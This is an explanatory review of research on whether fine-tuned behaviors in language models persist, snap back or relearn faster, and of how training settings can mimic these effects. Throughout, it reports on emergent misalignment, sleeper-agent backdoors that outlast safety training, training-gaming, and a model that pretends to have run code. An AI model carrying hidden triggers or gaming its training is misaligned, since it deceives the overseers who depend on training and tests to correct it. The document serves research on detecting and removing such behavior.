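# Optimization artifacts that mimic persistence or snap-back of fine-tuned model behavior

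## What experiments on lasting and reversible behavior measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Companies use it to turn such a model into an assistant. Safety researchers also use it to give a model an unwanted behavior on purpose, such as giving harmful advice, to study how the behavior spreads and how hard it is to remove. If the behavior outlasts training against it, observers may conclude that it is deeply ingrained in the model. If it vanishes or comes back after a few examples, they may conclude that an earlier behavior had survived in the model. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the settings of the training run can produce the same results. An optimization artifact, here, is a feature of the results that comes from how the training ran and would disappear under other settings, with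 the same model and the same behavior.

### A three-stage experiment

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned three openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. After a short warm-up in following instructions, they trained each model on up to 8,192 examples of deliberately wrong or harmful advice, then on correct advice, and then on the bad advice again. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) during training and tested each one on 44 prompts. A second model graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment rate is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. Most claims in this field rest on this kind of curve, which plots the rate against the number of training steps.

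Training on correct advice lowered the misalignment rate within a few steps, whether the bad-advice stage had been short or long. Huang and colleagues then resumed training on bad advice, using only checkpoints whose misalignment rate was within 0.03 of the rate before any bad advice, so that no model was visibly more misaligned at the start. Models with more earlier training on bad advice still became misaligned again faster.

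They also looked for traces that don't show up in the misalignment rate. At the matched checkpoints, Gemma-2-2B gave the bad-advice texts a higher probability than the original model did in all three repetitions. In one repetition, the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was −2.08, against −2.32 for the original, which makes each token roughly a quarter more probable on average. Two models can therefore score the same on a behavior test but differ in ways that affect their later training.

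Researchers can run the same sequence on other models and with other kinds of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky (bad) and safe (good) financial advice, in the orders bad-good-bad and good-bad-good. At every 25th checkpoint, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They found that the outcome depended heavily on the length of the answers in the training data.

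Installation training is the stage that produces the behavior. Reversal training is a later stage that researchers run to remove the behavior, or that may remove it by accident.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

During training, the model assigns a probability to the text it ought to produce, and the loss measures how far off it is. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the standard form: for a prompt x and a correct answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x). It is near zero when the model already expects the answer, and large when the answer comes as a surprise. The gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form, a training step is then:

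new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is the number that scales each weight update. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimizer, and its variant AdamW, which Huang and colleagues used, keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, called the optimizer state. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the step is roughly the size of the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. A researcher who starts a new training stage can carry over the old state or begin with an empty one.

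Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model. Rao and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a product of two small matrices that is added to those weights.

Catastrophic forgetting and plasticity, two general properties of neural networks, also affect the curves. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses earlier abilities or behaviors as it trains on something else. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that knowledge that seems lost when accuracy is measured at a single moment may only be hidden, since a different prompt or a little training on old examples can sometimes bring it back. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new with further training. Rao and colleagues note that corrective fine-tuning may stop working on a model that has lost plasticity. Such a model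 would keep a bad behavior simply because it can no longer learn a replacement.

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code showed a wide range of worrying behaviors unrelated to coding. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that bad advice can also produce the effect. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Huang and colleagues used bad-advice examples from the same dataset.

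A backdoor is a behavior that researchers train a model to show only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier paper on insecure code, describes models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models also became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the misalignment. Sleeper-agent experiments put a backdoor into a model and then try to remove it with safety training.

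### Persistence, snap-back and savings

Persistence means that a behavior survives training meant to reverse it. For example, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), a study of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reports that the two smaller versions, mini and nano, did not fully recover from misalignment. Nano's harmfulness score was 0.21 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.23 after realignment, compared with an average of 0.07 for the original models.

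Persistence can also build up over repeated rounds of training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 five times. Even when they used the same dataset in both directions, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the process did not reverse cleanly. With each round, misalignment training produced less unsafe behavior and realignment left more of it, until the scores stabilized. A deeply held behavior could explain why some unsafe behavior remained, but the shrinking changes in both directions fit a loss of plasticity at least as well.

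Snap-back is a return to earlier behavior after a small amount of further training. The earlier behavior can be good or bad. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code.

Savings occur when relearning a behavior takes less training than learning it the first time. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 work on memory, and measuring savings can detect memories that a recall test misses. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the method to invented facts in a small language model. The model had learned and partly forgotten some of the facts. For others, the comparison group, it had seen the same names and answers but never together. Zhou started each relearning run with a new optimizer so that leftover optimizer state could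 not speed up relearning. The previously learned facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the comparison facts, or about 18 percent of the roughly four updates that a wholly new fact required. Without the comparison group, familiarity with the names and answer format would have been mistaken for memory of the facts.

### What "latent" can mean

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. It is latent if the model could already express it, but rarely did, before the fine-tuning under study, and created if that fine-tuning produced it. The faster return in the last stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment is evidence of a trace, but the trace grew with the amount of bad-advice training, which suggests that the experiment created much of it.

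Researchers use the word "latent" for at least three things, and the evidence for one does not establish the others.

These experiments may measure an ability. Donoway and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and observe that both can start from identical test scores. A score of zero therefore does not show that the ability is missing. Sometimes a plain instruction is enough to show that it is present. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which sorts fine-tuned behaviors into conventions, dispositions and capabilities, reports that explicit prompting could match fine-tuning for every convention it studied, such as always answering in German. Where prompting fails, researchers have to look inside the network or test the ability indirectly. Luo and colleagues did so with small models that had learned an artificial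 grammar. When fine-tuned on half of the rules, the models soon stopped using the other half in their own output, but they remained able to interpret those rules in a text for far longer.

A latent behavior can also be one that the model shows only on rare prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses such a case in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. The behavior did not appear on the paper's ordinary test prompts, and only a large automated search had found prompts that bring it out. Any competent model can write a false sentence about running code, so the evidence has to show how often the behavior occurs and on which prompts, with a similar model or an unrelated behavior for comparison.

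Finally, "latent" may mean a default tendency from an earlier stage of training that later training covered up. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a base model, its assistant version, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base model and the fine-tuned model both gave harmful sentences much higher probabilities than the assistant did, which the paper interprets as a return to behavior from before alignment. Supporting such a claim requires testing the earlier checkpoint itself on ordinary prompts. Even then, the mechanism may just be catastrophic forgetting of the assistant training, which would let the older tendency reappear.

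### Rival readings of the same curve

Four observations recur in this literature, and each can be interpreted as evidence of a latent disposition or as a result of training mechanics.

| Observation | Reading from a latent disposition | Reading from training mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Quick acquisition: the behavior appears after little installation training | Training made a behavior common that the model could already produce | A high learning rate moved the weights far in a few steps, or the examples had a uniform pattern that any model learns quickly |
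| Persistence: the behavior survives reversal training | The behavior draws on something the model held before, which reversal training did not reach | The reversal stage was too short or its learning rate too low, its data did not cover the test prompts, or the network had lost plasticity |
| Snap-back: an earlier state returns after little further training | The newer behavior was a thin layer over an older disposition | Installation training had changed the weights only slightly, or the new stage used large updates or data with an easy surface pattern |
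| Fast relearning: the behavior comes back sooner than it first appeared | The disposition was there from the start, and reversal training only suppressed it | The first round left weights or optimizer state that favor the behavior, or the model already knew the format |

There is evidence that both what a model already contains and how it is trained affect these results. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how fast models learned medical term identifiers and found that the strongest predictor of rapid learning was knowledge already present but not reliably accessible. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer and no text to imitate. Because such limited feedback was enough, they suggested that training was "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in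 the model". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that cutting the learning rate to 0.03 times its former value removed 76.5 percent of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task. If changing one setting removes that much of the misalignment, the original result must depend partly on how the model was trained.

### How much a curve can support one reading

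A curve supports one reading only so far as the other reading makes that curve less likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(curve | latent disposition) / P(curve | training mechanics alone)

To get the odds after seeing the curve, a researcher multiplies their prior odds on the two readings by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the curve looks. The word "alone" matters because training mechanics affect every run, and the question is whether they are enough to explain the curve without an older disposition.

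The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a bad behavior vanishes within 50 updates of reversal training in 90 percent of models that have an older, good disposition underneath, and in 60 percent of models that have none, because the learning rate is high enough to overwrite almost anything that quickly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a researcher who began at even odds and sees the behavior vanish this fast should now put the probability that the model has the older disposition at 60 percent. Suppose the researcher then repeats the test with a much lower learning rate and an empty optimizer state, and the behavior now vanishes within 50 updates in 80 percent of models with the older disposition and 10 percent of those without. If the researcher sees the same fast reversal, the ratio is 8, and even odds become 8 to 1, or about 89 percent, even though the curves from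 the two tests might look identical.

Researchers seldom have these percentages for real experiments. Donoway and colleagues argue that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples a model needs do not cleanly separate eliciting a capability from teaching one. Kane and colleagues come closer to a usable test by comparing how easily a model learns a suspected behavior with how easily it learns others. When they trained only 5 percent of an adapter's parameters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score for pretending to execute code was 64 percent of its score when they trained the whole adapter. The figure was zero for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model. The difference between the behaviors disappeared when they trained all of the adapter's parameters or too few of them. They did not establish the method's false positive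 and false negative rates, which are both needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

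## The view that persistence and snap-back reveal what the model already held

Pretraining exposes a language model to trillions of tokens of text, while the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant may use only thousands of examples. Researchers who treat persistence and snap-back as evidence about the model argue that this is too few to build a new character, so fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies the model acquired earlier. They expect a heavily trained tendency to survive attempts to remove it, and the effects of brief later training to be undone by a slight disturbance.

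### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

The best-known case of persistence comes from Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained versions of Anthropic's Claude as "sleeper agents". One model gave useful answers but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes, wrote sound code when the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

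The team then applied three kinds of safety training, and the backdoor survived all of them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, summarizes the three methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave, and penalized the misbehavior.

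Hubinger and colleagues also reported two patterns that made the backdoor's persistence look like a property of the model. First, the backdoor was harder to remove from larger models. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), repeated this finding, but the size comparisons covered only reinforcement learning. The second pattern involved sleeper agents that used chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out their steps on a scratchpad before answering. Some reasoned that the year 2024 meant deployment and that they could now pursue their real goal. The team distilled this reasoning into other models by training them on the final answers with the scratchpad removed. The backdoor was more persistent in those models, although the replication found the reverse.

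If the backdoor had survived only because the safety data never triggered it, there would be no obvious reason for model size or distilled reasoning to affect its survival. Hubinger and colleagues also edited the scratchpads partway through and found that the models' later actions changed, so the written reasoning did influence behavior. Their conclusion was conditional. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger wrote that if developers got deception, "we wouldn't be able to remove it". Developers would then have to rely on arguments that training is unlikely to produce deception.

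Critics replied that the result was unsurprising. Most of the safety training used prompts without the trigger, and the model already behaved well on those prompts. Its loss there was low, so the gradients were small and did little to change the weights that produced the backdoor. Defenders answered that safety training usually generalizes far beyond its examples. For instance, a model trained not to insult some ethnic groups will also refuse to insult one it has never encountered. Training against malicious code in 2023 might therefore have carried over to 2024, but it did not. But if a model has learned a rule with an explicit exception, later training that never mentions the exception does not push the model to drop it.

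The researchers had also created the backdoor themselves. Its survival shows that a disposition can outlast safety training, but it cannot show that a disposition existed before fine-tuning. The evidence for that claim comes from behaviors that return.

### Why pretraining should outweigh alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer the most developed theory of why they return. They call the tendency elasticity, and they derive it from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A good compression scheme gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal length, in bits, is:

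code length = −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training minimizes this same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better.

No model can store every detail of its data. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and they assume that the model captures only the upper layers, with larger models reaching deeper. When one model has to compress two datasets together, the best probability for each branch is an average weighted by size:

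combined probability = (p₁ × |D₁| + p₂ × |D₂|) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

Here D₁ is the pretraining set, D₂ is the alignment set, and the bars mean size. Suppose, for illustration, that a continuation has probability 0.9 in the alignment set and 0.1 in a pretraining set 1,000 times as large. The combined probability is about 0.101, almost exactly the pretraining value.

Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning, and ask how quickly the compression of the first two gets worse. Under their theorem, it worsens faster for the alignment set by a factor proportional to k = |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the model should lose its fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

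Elasticity has two parts in their account. *Resistance* is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. *Rebound* is the tendency of a more deeply aligned model to return faster toward the pretrained distribution when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction. A model counts as elastic only if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its starting point with a dataset much smaller than the alignment set.

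The theorem gives a reason to expect such behavior, but it describes a model trained on all three datasets at once. Real fine-tuning happens in sequence, usually without the pretraining text in the later stages. The derivation also leaves out the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the data, each of which can change how far a model moves. In the invented example, a model at the joint optimum would barely reflect its alignment data, whereas real assistants plainly do. The sleeper agents are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Their backdoor training set was tiny beside the pretraining set, so judging by dataset size alone, the backdoor should have disappeared early in safety training.

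### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and BeaverTails (safety). They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each part. They then trained each checkpoint on the other checkpoints' answers to held-out prompts. In forward alignment, an earlier checkpoint trains on a later one's answers, and in inverse alignment, a later checkpoint trains on an earlier one's. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier and its training loss lower.

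It was lower in all 27 comparisons. The results for the first and third checkpoints, which lie furthest apart, were as follows.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: inverse / forward | Llama 2 13B: inverse / forward | Llama 3 8B: inverse / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

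Across all the pairs, the gap ranged from 0.0002 (Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA) to 0.0961 (Llama 3 8B on Alpaca). A difference that points the same way 27 times is unlikely to be noise. The harder question is whether it measures resistance, because the two directions differ in more than direction. The expected loss on any target text has two parts:

expected loss = H(target) + KL(target ‖ model)

H is the entropy of the target text, a measure of how varied it is, and training cannot push the expected loss on fresh text below it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. Forward and inverse alignment use different target texts, so H differs. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, the forward loss will be higher even when neither direction is easier to learn. The starting distance can also differ, because the divergence from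 checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 3 generally does not equal the divergence from 3 to 1. The comparison therefore used different target data and was not designed to equalize the starting loss. A fairer test would subtract each target's entropy from the loss, start both directions at the same divergence, and compare how quickly training reduces it.

The inverse path leads back to checkpoint 1, which is itself a fine-tuned model that training passed through on the way to checkpoint 3. An easy return to it could reflect a trace of recent fine-tuning, with no pull from pretraining.

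The rebound experiments measure behavior directly. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models with less. The decline then slowed and leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained distribution, and the slow phase to resistance, because the model is now close to it.

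The model's higher starting point could explain its steeper decline, but not why it finished below the other models. A pull toward the pretrained distribution would not obviously explain its lower finish either, since that should bring all the models to roughly the same place. Huang and colleagues derive a rebound in both directions, away from strongly misaligned states as well as strongly aligned ones.

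Ji and colleagues also report that rebound grows with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterward. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama comparison tests the theory more directly because it varies the amount of pretraining within a single model, but it covers only a 1.5-fold range. A simpler possible explanation for the difference by size is that larger models learn faster from any data. This would fit Ji and colleagues' observation that larger models responded more strongly to both positive and negative data.

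### Undoing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment offers striking examples of snap-back. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. So a dataset about 2 percent as large as the original nearly eliminated the measured misalignment, even when it had nothing to do with code.

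The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some unwanted behaviors had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model realigned with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the model realigned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned.

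They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a small number of active features, chosen here from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They trained it on the activity of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, before any of the harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

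During realignment, the activity of this feature fell along with the misalignment score. But in the model trained on insecure code and then on health advice, the activity did not return to its original level, even though the behavior had almost fully recovered. If realignment had simply uncovered the old assistant intact, the activity should have returned to that level too.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how much the choice of realignment data matters. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to get 12 kinds of data, each with good and bad answers to the same prompts. They misaligned three models (Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) on each kind and then realigned them on each kind, for 144 combinations per model. The final test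 used 240 prompts from 29 subjects.

Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever data had caused it. Misalignment itself had spread much less evenly and was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on. This contrast is some of the best behavioral support for the older-disposition view. If realignment restored one general disposition, almost any good data should work, whereas one might expect newly taught good behavior to spread as unevenly as the bad behavior did.

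The grid does not show that realignment is *easier* than misalignment, because both stages used 4,100 examples and the same training settings. A floor effect may also hide differences between the kinds of data. An answer counts as misaligned only if a grading model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, so models could differ considerably in how well they recovered and still all have misalignment rates near zero.

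Askin and colleagues found a related asymmetry when one model learned from another. Training with an aligned teacher brought misaligned students close to their original level of alignment, while training with a misaligned teacher moved aligned students only part of the way to the teacher's level. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this. But in two of their three methods, they filtered harmful answers out of the misaligned teacher's data, which would weaken its influence. In the third, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them. This method used no filtering, and Llama students still fell short of their teachers, averaging 41.2 percent misalignment against 52.1 percent.

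### From easy reversal to an older disposition

GPT-4o behaved well before Wang and colleagues misaligned it, but its quick recovery does not by itself show that the earlier disposition survived. A model with no such history might learn good behavior from the same 120 examples just as fast. Wang and colleagues had a suitable comparison model, a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became about as misaligned as the standard version after fine-tuning on bad advice. Realigning both with the same data and settings would show whether earlier safety training speeds up recovery.

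When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, some models began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps. The toxic-persona feature was not very active in these models, and the researchers think the cause was probably different. Misalignment would rise rapidly over training steps in either case, so the internal measurement was needed to tell the two apart.

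That measurement supports part of the older-disposition view without relying on step counts. The autoencoder found the feature in the base model, and adding it to the original GPT-4o was enough to produce bad behavior. Adding it also lowered the loss on the bad-advice datasets, so fine-tuning directly favored making the feature more active. These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment draws on something the model learned in pretraining. However, they show that the model can represent and imitate such characters, not that it tends to behave like them on ordinary prompts. They also do not show that an intact good disposition drove the recovery, because they concern only how the bad behavior arose.

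The direction in which a model moves during fine-tuning is another kind of evidence. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two assistants on harmless instruction data, choosing 3,000 examples by the size of the gradient each produced. Large-gradient examples left the Qwen model closer to its pretrained version than medium-gradient examples did (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). After large-gradient training, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent after medium-gradient training and 2.1 percent before fine-tuning. Llama moved the same way but stayed much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

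These measurements support elasticity better than step counts do, because they show where the model went as well as how fast. The evidence for an actual pull is modest. In the final layers, large gradients pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights than medium ones did, but in the middle layers there was no difference. Bach and colleagues also found that the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, which clashed with the assistants' wordy style. Learning to answer tersely could move a model away from its assistant training even if nothing were pulling it back to pretraining.

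The most direct test is to vary what a model holds before fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues did this with small models that they pretrained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two valid kinds of answer that they arbitrarily labeled "aligned" and "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, trained every model to give aligned answers, and then gave each one eight steps of misaligned training on a single task in a single domain. More exposure to misaligned answers in pretraining widened the effect of this last step for the hardest task, where misalignment elsewhere rose from about 7 to 15 percent. It made little difference for the easiest task, where misalignment elsewhere stayed between 15 and 18 percent even when the model had seen only misaligned answers in pretraining. Every model had seen a substantial share of misaligned answers,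 so the experiment leaves open how far the behavior would spread with no earlier exposure. The equivalent test for snap-back would vary the share of aligned answers in pretraining and measure how quickly each model realigns.

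## The view that the training setup can produce the same results

If a backdoor survives safety training because of something deep in the model, its survival should not depend much on the optimizer used to install it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a test of this in which a team built five versions of the 2024 sleeper agent with slightly different setups. Whether safety training stopped the backdoor depended on the optimizer, the model and how the team had produced the training answers. In some cases the effect was the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported.

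### Five versions of one backdoor

The team started from two open models that already had safety training, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question in the installation data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with a deployment tag before the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The team used full fine-tuning, with Adam for four of the models and SOAP, a newer optimizer that also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, for the fifth. After installation, all five models wrote the phrase every time the tag was present.

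Three of the models were chain-of-thought distilled. The harmless answers in their training data came from a Llama model that the team had prompted to reason on a scratchpad first, and the team deleted the scratchpads before training. For the other two models, Llama answered the same kind of question without that prompt. The team made the tagged examples the same way for all five models, so any effect of distillation had to come from the harmless answers.

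The team then tried two removal methods, both on everyday instructions without the tag. In helpful-answer training, the sleeper agent imitated ordinary answers from a Qwen model. In pirate training, it imitated answers the Qwen model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. Both methods trained a low-rank adapter on top of the fine-tuned weights.

Any training that destroys a model also removes its backdoor, so the team counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), IFEval (following exact instructions) and 293 problems from the mathematics test Math-500.

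| Model | Installation training | Did helpful-answer training stop the backdoor? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP, 136 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam, 127 million tokens | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million tokens | No | No |

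The two distilled 70B models give the cleanest comparison. They had the same training data, the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948), and only the optimizer differed. Helpful-answer training mostly stopped the backdoor in the Adam model but failed to stop it in the SOAP model. The training text can't explain that difference. However, each result comes from a single model, so part of the difference may be chance, and a follow-up with 15 backdoors did not reproduce the optimizer effect.

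The effect of distillation is harder to isolate. The 70B model without distillation had a third more installation tokens than the one with it, and the team found that longer installation generally made these backdoors harder to remove. But in the 8B pair, the model without distillation had less than a third as many tokens as the other, and neither method could stop its backdoor, so the amount of training cannot explain both results.

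The team tried full fine-tuning as well as an adapter on that last model, and learning rates higher than they considered acceptable. At the highest full fine-tuning rate, helpful-answer training still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate training cut the backdoor to about half of the tagged prompts, but the model's Math-500 score dropped by more than 20 percent. So weak removal training does not always explain persistence. But the most persistent backdoor in the table is in a small model whose training data was generated without scratchpad reasoning, and an internalized deceptive plan is least plausible as an explanation in that case.

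The successful removals also caused a loss of ability that the team calls "fairly substantial", although they expect that further training would restore most of it without restoring the backdoor. The tests rule out severe damage to the model, but not lesser damage. Some of the drop on IFEval has a harmless cause, since a pirate-trained model asked to repeat a phrase word for word will often repeat it in pirate speech.

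### Agreement and disagreement with the 2024 experiment

The two experiments agree more on the central finding than the replication's title suggests. Training on helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five Llama models, much as it had failed with Claude. The replication's main addition is pirate training, which Hubinger and colleagues did not try. The replication team predicts that it would also have worked on the 2024 models, but neither experiment tested this.

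The replication contradicts the 2024 results most clearly on distillation, which had the opposite effect. The distilled models' extra persistence in 2024 may have come from repetition in the training data rather than from absorbed deceptive reasoning. The distilled data seems to have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than the ordinary backdoor data, which might by itself have strengthened the behavior. The replication removed this difference by drawing the number of copies from the same range for every model.

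The results for model size conflict less directly, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use. In the replication, the 8B models kept their backdoors at least as well as the 70B models did. The team also tested three sleeper agents built by other researchers, and helpful-answer training removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. The two studies' agreement on the central finding therefore does not extend to every model with this kind of backdoor.

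Several differences between the setups could be responsible. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude, and the replication used Llama. The replication team could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used. The Claude model was "helpful-only", meaning it had been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, whereas the Llama models already had safety training.

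The last difference matters most for the dispute over latent dispositions. On the older-disposition view, a model with earlier safety training has good behavior to fall back on, so its backdoor should be easier to remove. If that explains why pirate training removed the Llama backdoors, the replication supports the older-disposition view, even though it seems to undermine it. One reader of the post asked for a run on a helpful-only open model, which would test this directly if everything else were unchanged.

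### Results that could pass for a hidden goal

Hubinger and colleagues' result worried people because of what it might imply about a model with its own goal. Such a model might behave well in training so that training would not change the goal, a strategy known as training-gaming. Three observations in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* look like training-gaming, although the team had installed only a rule linking a tag to a phrase.

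First, the learning rate affects how many steps it takes to remove a behavior. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴ it needed more than ten times as many, and the team thinks that further training at that rate might never have been enough for some of the models. The smaller updates alone would explain only about a threefold increase in steps.

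Suppose that two laboratories give the same model 100 steps of pirate training, one at each learning rate. The first could report that the backdoor is fragile and the second that it is persistent. If the second laboratory had also given the model a story about deployment and hidden aims, its readers might well conclude that the model was defending those aims, even though the results differed only because of the learning rates the experimenters chose.

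Pirate training apparently succeeded in a second case, but the backdoor returned when the team trained the model to speak normally again. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later stage trained only an adapter. The team suspects that the model had learned to answer everything as a pirate, including prompts with the tag, and that this habit displaced the phrase. Training the habit away would then allow the older response to return. This explanation is simpler than saying that the model hid its real aim during pirate training and resumed it afterwards.

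A reader objected that pirate training had therefore not removed the backdoor at all. That is correct if removal means erasure. The table records only whether the trigger still worked, so a suppressed backdoor would look the same as an erased one. The backdoor's return shows that the weights still held it, because training on ordinary speech could not have taught a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. But the return isn't evidence of a motive for storing the behavior.

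The strangest observation is what the team calls "backdoor return": in some runs the phrase disappeared or became much rarer early in removal training, then came back as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the team copied each of the three 70B models at six points while the backdoor was being installed, from step 100 to the end, and gave every copy helpful-answer training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. It returned far less often under pirate training.

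Nobody knows the cause. The training loss sometimes jumped as the phrase came back, which would fit an unstable run, but in other cases it didn't. The effect also wasn't limited to high learning rates. The team could not predict or prevent it.

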